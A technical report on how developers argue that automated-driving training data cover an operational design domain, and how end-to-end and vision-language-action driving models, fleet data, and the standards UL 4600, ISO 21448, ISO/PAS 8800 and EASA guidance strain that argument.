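# End-to-end and foundation-model driving systems, and whether their training data can still be traced to an operating domain

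## Operating domains, coverage arguments and the move to end-to-end driving

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a human driver. Developers rarely design them to work everywhere. For example, a shuttle may serve one fixed route, and a motorway system may work only on divided roads in dry weather. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, or ODD. A claim that a vehicle is safe means little unless it includes where, when and in what weather it applies.

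For the learned parts of the system, developers traditionally used the training data to support such a claim. They listed the conditions, gathered examples of each, and showed that none was missing. Since about 2023 the industry has moved towards networks that learn the whole driving task from recordings of ordinary traffic, and more recently towards networks first trained on images and text from the web. With these networks, it is much harder to tell which training data represent which condition.

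### What an operating domain is for

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. It defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature" is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Each feature has a single ODD, which can include many variables, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limit. J3016 sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 to 4 all have ODD limits, while a Level 5 system could drive wherever and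 whenever a typically skilled person could.

J3016 imposes no requirements. The manufacturer writes the ODD, and according to a footnote, revenue and risk management may shape it as well as technical limits. Other work depends on this definition. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a page of guidance on assuring autonomous systems, asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then hands over to a driver or brings itself to a safe stop. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough may have to narrow the conditions further.

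The ODD also structures testing. ASAM, a standards body that works on a machine-readable ODD format, points out that the scenarios a vehicle may meet depend on its domain: pedestrians and cyclists for an urban shuttle, a four-lane divided road for a motorway chauffeur. And it tells engineers which data to collect. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe how developers at this stage specify the distance to drive in different countries, the weather, the split between day and night, and the mix of urban roads and highways. (The paper comes from Qualcomm, which supplies chips and software for driver assistance.)

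### The coverage argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its coverage argument is the claim that the training or test data include enough of every relevant condition in the ODD. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS, a published process for building safety cases, in which the data requirements follow from the safety requirements and the safety requirements refer to the ODD.

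1. State the domain. The developer writes down the roads, weather, light, traffic and places in which the system will operate.
2. Derive data requirements. Each condition becomes a demand on the dataset. Nothing in the description of the military-base vehicle excludes rain, so its developer owes examples in rain.
3. Collect and label. Drivers go out to find the conditions, or engineers simulate them, and annotators mark what each recording contains.
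4. Show that no condition is missing. The developer compares the dataset with the list, including combinations such as rain at dusk.
5. Test per condition, on data that had no influence on training. An average over all conditions could hide a failure in one of them.
6. Confine use to the domain. The vehicle operates only where the first five steps apply.

For the argument to hold, an engineer must be able to trace each ODD condition to the data that represent it, and each data item back to a condition. This can be called data-to-domain traceability. It requires provenance, a record of where the data came from, when and under what conditions they were collected, and how they were selected.

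The claim is attractive because an assessor can check it without understanding the inside of the network. If the data lack night-time rain, the developer can collect some or remove that condition from the domain. But the claim doesn't show that the model has learned from the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a traffic sign to distinguish two failures. A model may miss the sign because few training images contain it. It may also miss the sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to make the model worse at recognising that sign. An inventory of the data would reveal only the first problem, so the argument needs tests for each condition as well as a full dataset.

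Developers must also decide how detailed the list should be. *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a lightweight tool for assessing coverage, defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the domain, but acknowledges that exposing a system to every possible event is impractical. Formal measures partly address this. For instance, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) separates completeness (whether the data span the combinations) from representativeness (whether they occur in the right proportions). Lists also become outdated. In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), a safety analysis from NVIDIA, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues gave one of their highest risk scores to stale training data, citing e-scooters and new kinds of bicycle as examples. The score rests on expert judgement, but road conditions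 clearly do change after data collection ends.

Even for conventional systems, developers have stated coverage arguments more often than they have publicly demonstrated them. Abbaspour and colleagues found that existing surveys often don't show concretely how a safety goal leads to a measurable property of a dataset. This report therefore uses the older practice as a standard for comparison, without assuming that every manufacturer followed it.

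### From separate modules to one network

The older practice belonged to the modular stack, in which one component finds objects and lanes (perception), another predicts how other road users will move, another plans a path and another controls the vehicle. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* that most industrial systems used separate models for each task. This lets teams work independently, but each module passes on only a summary of what it found, including any errors, and the next module cannot recover what the summary left out.

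A training example for the perception module is typically a camera image or laser scan in which an annotator has marked the cars, pedestrians and lanes. If the developer follows a dataset specification, someone has also linked the example to a condition such as night, either by planning the drive for that condition or by tagging the recording afterwards. Because the perception module has its own output, a tester can measure how many pedestrians it detects at night and compare the result with a requirement.

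An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, early networks that produced control commands directly but coped badly with rare situations and unfamiliar surroundings. UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, is the academic landmark of the recent wave. Its paper won the best-paper award at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the system a conceptual turning point.

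UniAD still includes perception. It has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy (which areas other road users will fill), followed by a planner. The modules pass each other learned internal vectors instead of finished lists of objects, so training can adjust all of them to improve the final plan. Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained everything together for twenty. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in the United States and Singapore. Each training example was a stretch of video from several cameras, with the path the recording car had taken and human labels for objects and map elements. The dataset was small and well documented enough for someone to sort it by condition.

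Hu and colleagues also found that training with the intermediate tasks reduced the planner's average collision rate, from 0.773% with none of them to 0.430% with all of them. They warned that a network which goes straight from images to a path, with no supervision of perception, is "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability". Their evidence for the alternative was limited, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted, because it all came from open-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the evaluator compares the planned path with a recorded drive, so a mistake never changes what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs move the vehicle, usually in simulation, so an error affects the situations the system faces afterwards.

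*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presented a planner that needed no hand-drawn 3D labels. Its collision rate on the open-loop benchmark was 0.43% at a three-second planning horizon, against 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. It also beat VAD, another end-to-end model, by 41 points of driving score on a long closed-loop route in simulation. These benchmark results do not settle whether such a planner is safe on a road, but they show why a developer might stop producing the labels on which a coverage argument had relied.

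Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software marks the commercial move to end-to-end driving. It began to reach customers in January 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024). According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. Earlier versions already used a neural network for perception, but in version 12 the network also decided how to drive. In its *Q1 2024 Update* (2024), Tesla told shareholders that it could achieve autonomy with such networks, trained on "billions of miles of real-world data", though the product still required a driver's active supervision. These clip and mile totals measure the volume of training data but don't break it down by weather,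 road type or time of day.

In imitation learning, the simplest form of this training, each example pairs a recording with what the human driver did. The driver's actions serve as the label, so nobody has to record that the clip shows a roundabout in fog. At a demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Elon Musk stressed that version 12 contains no line of code about roundabouts. According to the same report, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full halt at stop signs, and Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. A dataset can therefore cover stop signs thoroughly and still teach the wrong behaviour at them. To catch this, somebody has to know that the condition exists and look at what the examples contain.

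### Driving models that start from a vision-language model

The third design adds a stage of training unrelated to driving. A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A vision-language model handles images and text together. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes fine-tuning such models directly to produce actions, and calls the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, includes models that write the action as text, from a command to turn left at an intersection to the numerical coordinates of a path. Other models predict a continuous trajectory.

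"Training example" can mean two things here. In the driving stage, it is a clip with a path, sometimes with a written explanation of the decision, as in NVIDIA's Alpamayo. In pretraining, it may be a web photograph with a caption. No one assigned that photograph to an operating condition, because there was no vehicle or ODD when it entered the dataset, but it may still affect how the car responds to a horse on the road.

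Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that older systems depended on fixed rules and finite labelled datasets, which cannot capture the variety of rare situations. They see broad pretraining as the reason to use foundation models, since it could help a vehicle decide well in situations it has not met. If they are right, a condition's absence from the driving data no longer implies that the system will fail in it. But an inventory of that data cannot show that the system is competent there either, because nobody can point to the data responsible. Wu and colleagues still list missing edge cases, such as extreme weather or the aftermath of an accident, as a cause of dangerous failure.

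### Where the links can break

Unplanned collection is the first threat to the argument. Under a dataset specification, the aim is to cover the required conditions with as few kilometres as possible. Xu and colleagues propose ranking recorded scenarios by their value to the current model instead:

V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s|θ) + w_d · D(s|D_train)

R is how dangerous scenario s is, U is how uncertain the model with parameters θ is about it, D is how far it lies from the existing training data, and the w terms are weights. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but no term refers to the ODD, and a condition that no car has recorded never receives a score. Xu and colleagues also call for records that link each version of the model to the data behind it. These records would show why a new version got worse, but would not by themselves link a clip to an operating condition such as fog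 or a roundabout.

Labels may be missing or machine-generated. Automatic labelling scales far better than human annotation, but Xu and colleagues note that it introduces noise, misalignment and drift over time. If software also assigns the weather and road type, its mistakes affect every statement about coverage, and they could well cluster in the unusual conditions that matter most. With a pretrained model, even the company that builds the car may not know what some of the training data contains.

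Synthetic data present nearly the opposite difficulty. A world model, a generative model that predicts or produces driving scenes, can generate snow on request, so each clip is linked to its condition from the start. But it must still be shown that the snow, and the behaviour of the traffic in it, are realistic. Xu and colleagues warn that such data need careful calibration to avoid drifting from real-world dynamics.

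Testing also changes when a system has no separate perception output. Pitale and colleagues observe that an end-to-end model would appear as a single node in a traditional fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to component failures. Hybrid designs such as UniAD keep outputs that a tester can inspect, but inspecting them proves less than in a modular system. Hu and colleagues report cases in which the tracker missed objects and the planned path was still reasonable. This is a strength of the planner, but it also means that an assessor can no longer infer from a detection score for pedestrians at night how the car will behave around them.

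*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes using a deterministic mathematical method to derive the ODD from the data instead of writing it first. An ODD derived this way might serve well as a limit on use, but it could not reveal that a condition is missing from the data, because its boundary would be based on those same data.

Three questions have to be settled case by case. The first is which of the six steps developers of broadly trained driving systems can still carry out. The second is what developers and their regulators have used instead of the other steps. The third is whether a limit on where such a system may drive has a sound basis when nobody can match its training data to its operating domain.

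## A braking function whose dataset is designed from its operating domain

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. This task is much narrower than driving, so a developer can realistically list the situations where the system must work and collect data for each. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a formal way to do this. The paper outlines a doctoral project at the Technische Universität Ilmenau and names emergency braking as one of three applications, alongside unmanned aircraft and the detection of free space around a car.

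### From scenarios to data points and back

Rabe treats the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a motion model for the vehicle itself, motion models for any other road users, and a description of the environment. A motion model specifies the region an object may occupy, its range of speeds and the paths it may follow. The environment might be a city street with at least 500 lux of light. Constraints then remove combinations that make no sense. Rabe explains all this in words, but in symbols it could look like this:

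O = {(e, I, c) : e ∈ E, I ⊆ M, c ∈ C, and the constraints hold}

E contains the motion models for the vehicle, M those for other road users, and C the possible environments. For emergency braking, one scenario in O might be a car going straight at 30 to 50 km/h while a pedestrian crosses from the right on a city street in daytime rain.

A support function links each scenario s to the data points d in the dataset D that show it:

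supp(s) = {d ∈ D : d is an instance of s}

For the scenario above, supp(s) contains every recording of a pedestrian crossing from the right, in daytime rain, in front of a car at that speed. Read backwards, the function gives the scenarios to which a recording belongs. This is data-to-domain traceability in both directions, and it allows an engineer to check three properties:

- Completeness: |supp(s)| ≥ 1 for every s in O. Each scenario has at least one data point.
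- Sufficient support: |supp(s)| ≥ n(s) for every s in O, where n(s) is the minimum number of data points for that scenario. Rabe proposes no values for it.
- Support distribution: |supp(s)| / N ≈ p(s), where N is the sum of |supp(s)| over all scenarios and p(s) is the share that scenario s should have. This checks whether the dataset represents the ODD without bias.

The last two can conflict. Suppose a scenario makes up one in a million recordings of ordinary traffic, and the developer wants 100 examples. A dataset with natural proportions would need 100 million recordings. Any smaller dataset with 100 examples would over-represent the scenario.

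The process for building the dataset has five steps:

1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language, so that engineers and other stakeholders can discuss it.
2. Break the description into dimensions, such as road type, weather and the presence of other vehicles.
3. Write the formal ODD, which lists the scenarios the vehicle may encounter.
4. Examine an existing dataset along the same dimensions.
5. Adapt the dataset, by removing data points that no scenario needs and collecting new ones where support is missing or too low.

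KITTI, a widely used public driving dataset, contains only sunny and cloudy daytime scenes. For a braking function that must work in rain, step 4 would reveal that rain scenes are missing, and step 5 would add recordings made in rain. If the ODD required at least 500 lux, step 5 would also remove night-time recordings from a larger dataset that included them.

This design has no results yet. Rabe promises in the abstract a much smaller dataset with no loss of performance, but leaves the measurements on KITTI and two other public datasets for later. The paper also gives no scenario list or data counts for emergency braking. It builds on *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain* (Rabe, Milz and Mäder, 2021), which surveys development methods but does not test this one.

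### What the aviation regulator asks of the data

Rabe argues that the safety standards for road vehicles lack explicit support for managing datasets, and therefore draws on objectives from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks a company seeking approval to define the parameters of the learned component's ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the wider system (objective DA-03). Some parameters may exist only at the component level, such as the contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

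The company then writes requirements for the data, including their origin, annotation, completeness and representativeness (DA-04). It collects data according to the ODD (DM-01), divides them into separate training, validation and test sets (DM-06), and verifies them against the requirements (DM-07). It should be able to trace each dataset back to the source data and reproduce every operation in between.

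For data from outside the company, the company may start the trace at a later stage if it explains how the data were managed before that point. A carmaker that adapts someone else's pretrained model could hardly give this explanation for web training images it has never seen.

EASA acknowledges that completeness is difficult to assess. It expects a case-by-case judgement using several methods and, usually, "extensive expert work and expert judgement". Completeness is even harder to assess for images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

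These objectives are guidance, and they apply to aircraft. EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Comments on the proposed specifications closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

### What a million clips can fill

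One method EASA suggests for assessing completeness is to divide each parameter into intervals, which splits the space of operating conditions into boxes, and then count the data points in each box. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of parameters.

Suppose a developer describes emergency braking with ten attributes: the car's speed, road type, light, weather, road surface, the kind of road user ahead, that road user's direction, speed and distance, and how much of the road user is hidden. Each attribute has five values. For simplicity, assume every combination is possible.

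| What must appear at least once | Number to cover | Fewest clips that could do it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | between 25 and 50 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | at least 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Two attributes can be chosen in 45 ways, each with 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125 pairs. A single clip contains 45 of these pairs but only one full combination, so a million clips can cover at most 10.2% of the full combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, repeats would lower this to about 9.7%, while each pair would appear in roughly 40,000 clips. From the same data, the developer could truthfully report complete coverage of pairs or less than 10% coverage of full combinations.

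Pairs of conditions are easier to cover, but some hazards arise only when three or more conditions combine, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night on a wet road that reflects headlights. Some conditions are also much rarer in traffic than others. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows snow and, independently, one in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user. One clip in ten million would then show both, so a million clips would have only about a 10% chance of containing even this pair.

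*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the boxes for a real system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft by advising them on vertical movement. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until closest approach and the previous advice. Dividing these into intervals gives 55,296,000 boxes. The team then treated the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. Their 1.97 million rows of simulated data fell into 6,455 of these, or 3.36%.

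The next step removed boxes from which a near-collision was out of reach. With τ seconds left, the altitude difference can be at most

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 3200 · τ / 60) feet

Here 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD, 100 feet is the threshold for a near-collision, and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest the aircraft can close the vertical gap. With six seconds left, only vertical differences up to 420 feet matter. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 boxes, of which the data filled 2,001 (2.62%).

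Coverage fell because about 69% of the filled boxes were among those removed. The dataset was large, but nobody had generated it with coverage in mind, and the team considered most of the conditions it reached uncritical. The method's useful output is a list of the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new simulations. For a braking system on real roads, they would have to stage the missing situations or wait for them to occur.

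### Where the method depends on judgement

Coverage depends on the attributes chosen in step 2. If the list for emergency braking omits low sun, the developer can fill every box without recording any glare. Developers also have a reason to keep the list short, because fewer attributes make full coverage easier to reach. EASA wants subject-matter experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the ODD from a description of how the system will operate and a breakdown of its functions. This makes the choice of attributes easier to inspect, but experts can still overlook a condition.

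Constraints need the same scrutiny. In Rabe's example, they would exclude a car crossing a highway as implausible, although a car that has spun out of control can do this and emergency braking exists partly for such situations. The altitude limit used by Stefani and colleagues is safer because it is based on how fast aircraft can move, not on what engineers expect to see.

A filled box also doesn't prove that the system performs well there. Stefani and colleagues count a box as covered after a single scenario and call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They add that their measure describes the inputs, not the network's internal representation, where quite different conditions may look almost the same.

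EASA also asks for mathematical bounds on how much worse a model could perform on new data than in development. However, it notes that these bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data.

A coverage argument also needs separate tests for each condition. If a braking system passes all 100 independent tests in one box, its true failure rate there could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level. Running 100 tests in every box in the illustration would take nearly a billion tests.

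### What a fleet-trained driver lacks

The support function needs a label for every dimension of every recording, but fleet clips usually lack these labels. Software can add some of them later. For example, *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* presents a semi-automated tool that checks whether ODD attributes appear in two common driving datasets.

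A narrow task also helps, because in most braking scenarios engineers can say in advance what the car should do. An end-to-end driving system must also merge, turn and give way, and its actions affect which situation comes next. Its list of scenarios is therefore much longer, and many of them have several acceptable responses.

With a pretrained model, nobody can calculate the support function for the whole dataset D, because part of D is unknown. Step 5, which discards data from outside the ODD, would also defeat the purpose of such a model.

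The method still works for test data, because engineers can build a test set from a list of scenarios whatever data the network was trained on. They could no longer claim that the training data cover the domain, but they could still show which conditions they had tested the system in and how it performed.

### Deriving the operating domain from the data

A developer who has recordings but no scenario list could try the reverse approach. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* starts from recorded conditions, each expressed as a list of numbers. Every distinct recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A new condition x has an affinity to anchor i that depends on the distance between them:

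α_i(x) = exp(−½ · Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / w_ik²)

The sum runs over the parameters k, such as altitude or vertical speed, and w_ik sets how far the anchor's influence reaches along each. Affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The method calculates the widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors, so an isolated anchor has less reach than one in a dense region. It then combines the affinities:

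α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x))

If two anchors each give an affinity of 0.6 and the rest give none, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the method may wrongly exclude, and held-back recordings then determine ζ. If the developer also supplies conditions known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential anchors until affinity at those points is low enough. Exact repeats don't change the boundary, so more data doesn't by itself enlarge the domain.

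The main test used the vertical part (622,110 anchors) and the horizontal part (385,925 anchors) of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The true ODD was known, so the researchers could check a million sample conditions against it. More than 99% of the conditions the method placed inside the domain belonged there. Accepting every sample would have been right 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

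But the method also rejected many valid conditions. With a threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those recorded, it accepted only 59% of the valid vertical samples and 46% of the horizontal ones. The recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain. Rejecting valid conditions is the safer kind of error when the method is used to limit a vehicle's use, although it could keep the vehicle out of places where it would drive well.

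The more serious limitation is that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the domain. If a fleet regularly records drivers rolling through stop signs, those junctions count as well-supported conditions. The researchers therefore present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. They have not tested it on mislabelled data or on conditions that change between development and use.

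Scaling the method up to driving would be difficult too. In a sparse test with only five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived region overlapped the true one by at most 3% under the default rule for the widths, and by up to 59% with another setting. Driving involves many more parameters, and someone must first decide which ones matter, such as rain, light and road type, and then measure them in each camera clip.

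## UL 4600, ISO 21448 and the EU AI Act applied to fleet-scale data

Counting the recordings behind each scenario is a strict way to show that data cover an operating domain. The documents that carmakers and their assessors use are less strict. UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is law, but its rules on training data do not apply directly to cars. All four deal with data in some form, but none sets a minimum number of recordings, so a developer with millions of hours of fleet video has some room to argue that it complies.

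### UL 4600 and the conditions a developer leaves out

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should contain for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The current third edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Much of the standard consists of prompt elements, which are lists of topics the developer must consider when arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

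The scope of UL 4600 covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data (UL, 2023). It also covers how a developer collects and manages engineering data, which would include a record of provenance. UL describes the standard's prompt lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever matters in their own operational design domain (ODD).

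A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but must argue that the exclusion itself doesn't create unacceptable risk. UL gives snow as an example. If the ODD excludes snow, the safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast. The developer might argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and show that snow is rare enough in that location for such stops to be acceptable. Similarly, a developer who excludes unpaved roads must consider roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

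This is demanding for a fleet-trained system, because the developer can exclude a poorly covered condition only if somebody knows that the data cover it poorly. An engineer would see the gap in a designed dataset's list of conditions, but with fleet video has to think of the condition first and then search for it.

UL 4600 also connects the safety case to what happens on the road. Edge Case Research (2020), whose Philip Koopman helped develop the standard, describes indicators that check whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true and whether field data look as expected. When an indicator raises an alert, engineers look for the root cause, which may lie in the training data. A data engine similarly finds a failure, collects more examples and retrains the network, but UL 4600 also requires the developer to correct the safety case. If the safety case assumes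 that flooded roads are rare and the vehicles keep meeting them, training on more flood clips may improve the driving but does not correct the assumption.

A developer with fleet data could probably conform to UL 4600, because the standard does not require any particular technology or kind of dataset. UL Standards & Engagement also notes that it defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Outsiders would learn fairly little from conformity. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer, and that the developer need not publish the safety case. A company could therefore announce that it conforms without revealing how it dealt with gaps in its training data.

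UL 4600 excludes any safety argument that relies on a human to drive or supervise the system. Tesla's version 12 requires active supervision, so it falls largely outside the standard, although parts of the standard could still be useful for such a system.

### ISO 21448 and hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 (first edition 2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). For example, a camera may work perfectly and still fail to show a red light against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour.

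ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer identifies the triggering conditions, changes the design or restricts its use, and tests the result. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through varied road testing, until there is a reasonable argument that the remaining risk is low enough.

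Simkin (2023) notes in *AI and Functional Safety* that ISO 21448 gives guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2. The annex is informative, so it sets no requirements. Pitale and colleagues describe the standard's emphasis on data-related measures. One is a process failure analysis for training, in which engineers consider how each step of data preparation could go wrong. Another is to examine how the trained model reaches its decisions.

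Fleet data have an advantage in capturing rare hazards. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. A planned collection of 1,000 hours would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million hours of ordinary driving would contain it about 100 times. A planned dataset also tends to contain the conditions its designers anticipated, while ISO 21448 is partly about unanticipated conditions.

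But a recorded hazard remains unknown if nobody recognises it in the video. Triggering conditions are easy to miss because they depend on the system. A human driver may pass a half-hidden stop sign without difficulty, so nothing in the recording suggests that the network would fail there. To find out, the developer would have to run the network on the same video or recreate the scene in simulation.

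Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and so makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. A list of triggering conditions compiled for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Fleet developers retrain often, so they would need to repeat the relevant tests after each significant update.

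A developer could meet the aims of ISO 21448 with fleet data, and perhaps find more hazards than with a designed collection. But *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software malfunctions, insufficient for automation at Levels 3 to 5. It recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer document on the safety of automated driving.

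### ISO/PAS 8800 and the life of a dataset

In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system depends on its data. A month later, ISO partly addressed this gap by releasing ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, which is a type of document that can precede a full international standard. The first edition concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Clause 11 covers data. Jama Software (2025) explained in a webinar that developers should apply the specification together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

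Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the data requirements in a guide for the British standards body BSI. A developer who claims conformity must:

- define a life cycle for the datasets, from gathering and checking them to maintaining them after release;
- decide which properties of the data matter for safety;
- analyse the data for insufficiencies, find their root causes and work out whether they could violate a safety requirement;
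- write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those insufficiencies;
- trace the dataset requirements to the safety requirements of the AI system.

The life cycle must also allow for new versions of the dataset when engineers find problems in vehicles on the road, a requirement that suits a data engine well.

Hawkins works through an example in which a network recognises road signs in the UK. One safety requirement from the vehicle-level analysis is that the network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Hawkins translates this and two other safety requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must reach this score across six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign.

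The example sets five data requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs used in the UK, and have label boxes that enclose the whole sign. Each sign must have the same number of samples, and the samples must represent each viable combination of the six features. The available data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The engineers remove signs that don't apply in the UK, merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because the data contain too few.

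The example shows how much judgement goes into designing even a small dataset. The values Hawkins lists for the six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would require 74,304 images, but only 52,000 are available. The engineers can exclude combinations that aren't "viable", but they would have to exclude at least 30% before the dataset could contain all the rest. They also balance the dataset partly by changing what counts as a class. This may be harmless if the car responds to all wildlife warnings in the same way, but someone has to justify the change.

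Labels are the main obstacle for a fleet developer. Suppose a company has a million hours of video, or 360 million ten-second clips, and wants to show that it includes a condition found in one clip in 100,000. About 3,600 clips contain it. Software that recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other clips would return about 3,420 correct results and 360,000 false ones, so the raw count would be useless as evidence. However, a person could check every flagged clip in about 1,000 hours, at ten seconds each, which a large company can afford.

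A fleet developer can often show that a named condition is present in the data. It is harder to show that the list of conditions is complete, or that the 180 clips the software missed don't share an important feature, such as darkness.

Dataset requirements are harder to apply to pretrained models. Hawkins's engineers start with a network from an autonomous truck and then train it on the road-sign data. They justify this in a development log by arguing that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes, but they don't inventory the truck's training data. A company that starts from a vision-language model could try the same approach, but a model trained on web images has no earlier driving task to compare with the new one. Pitale and colleagues find that current standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, lack specific provisions for foundation models. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a life cycle for the datasets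 "used in the development of the AI system", and a developer and an assessor could reasonably disagree about whether this includes another company's pretraining data.

### A safety framework for the data flywheel

Abbaspour and colleagues try to adapt ISO/PAS 8800 to how fleet developers work. Their framework places the stages of the dataset life cycle around the data engine, which they call a data flywheel. Developers map each safety requirement and aspect of the ODD to a dataset requirement, design and build the dataset, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it as conditions change.

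ISO/PAS 8800 includes nine data properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Temporality concerns whether the data are still current. Independence means that information must not leak between training and test data, as happens when neighbouring frames from one video end up in both.

Independence is a particular concern for fleets because customers drive the same roads repeatedly. A random split of their clips could put Monday's commute in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets, which found that mapping models performed significantly worse once the researchers separated training and test data by location. A fleet developer can also split data by location, but needs reliable records of where each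 clip was recorded.

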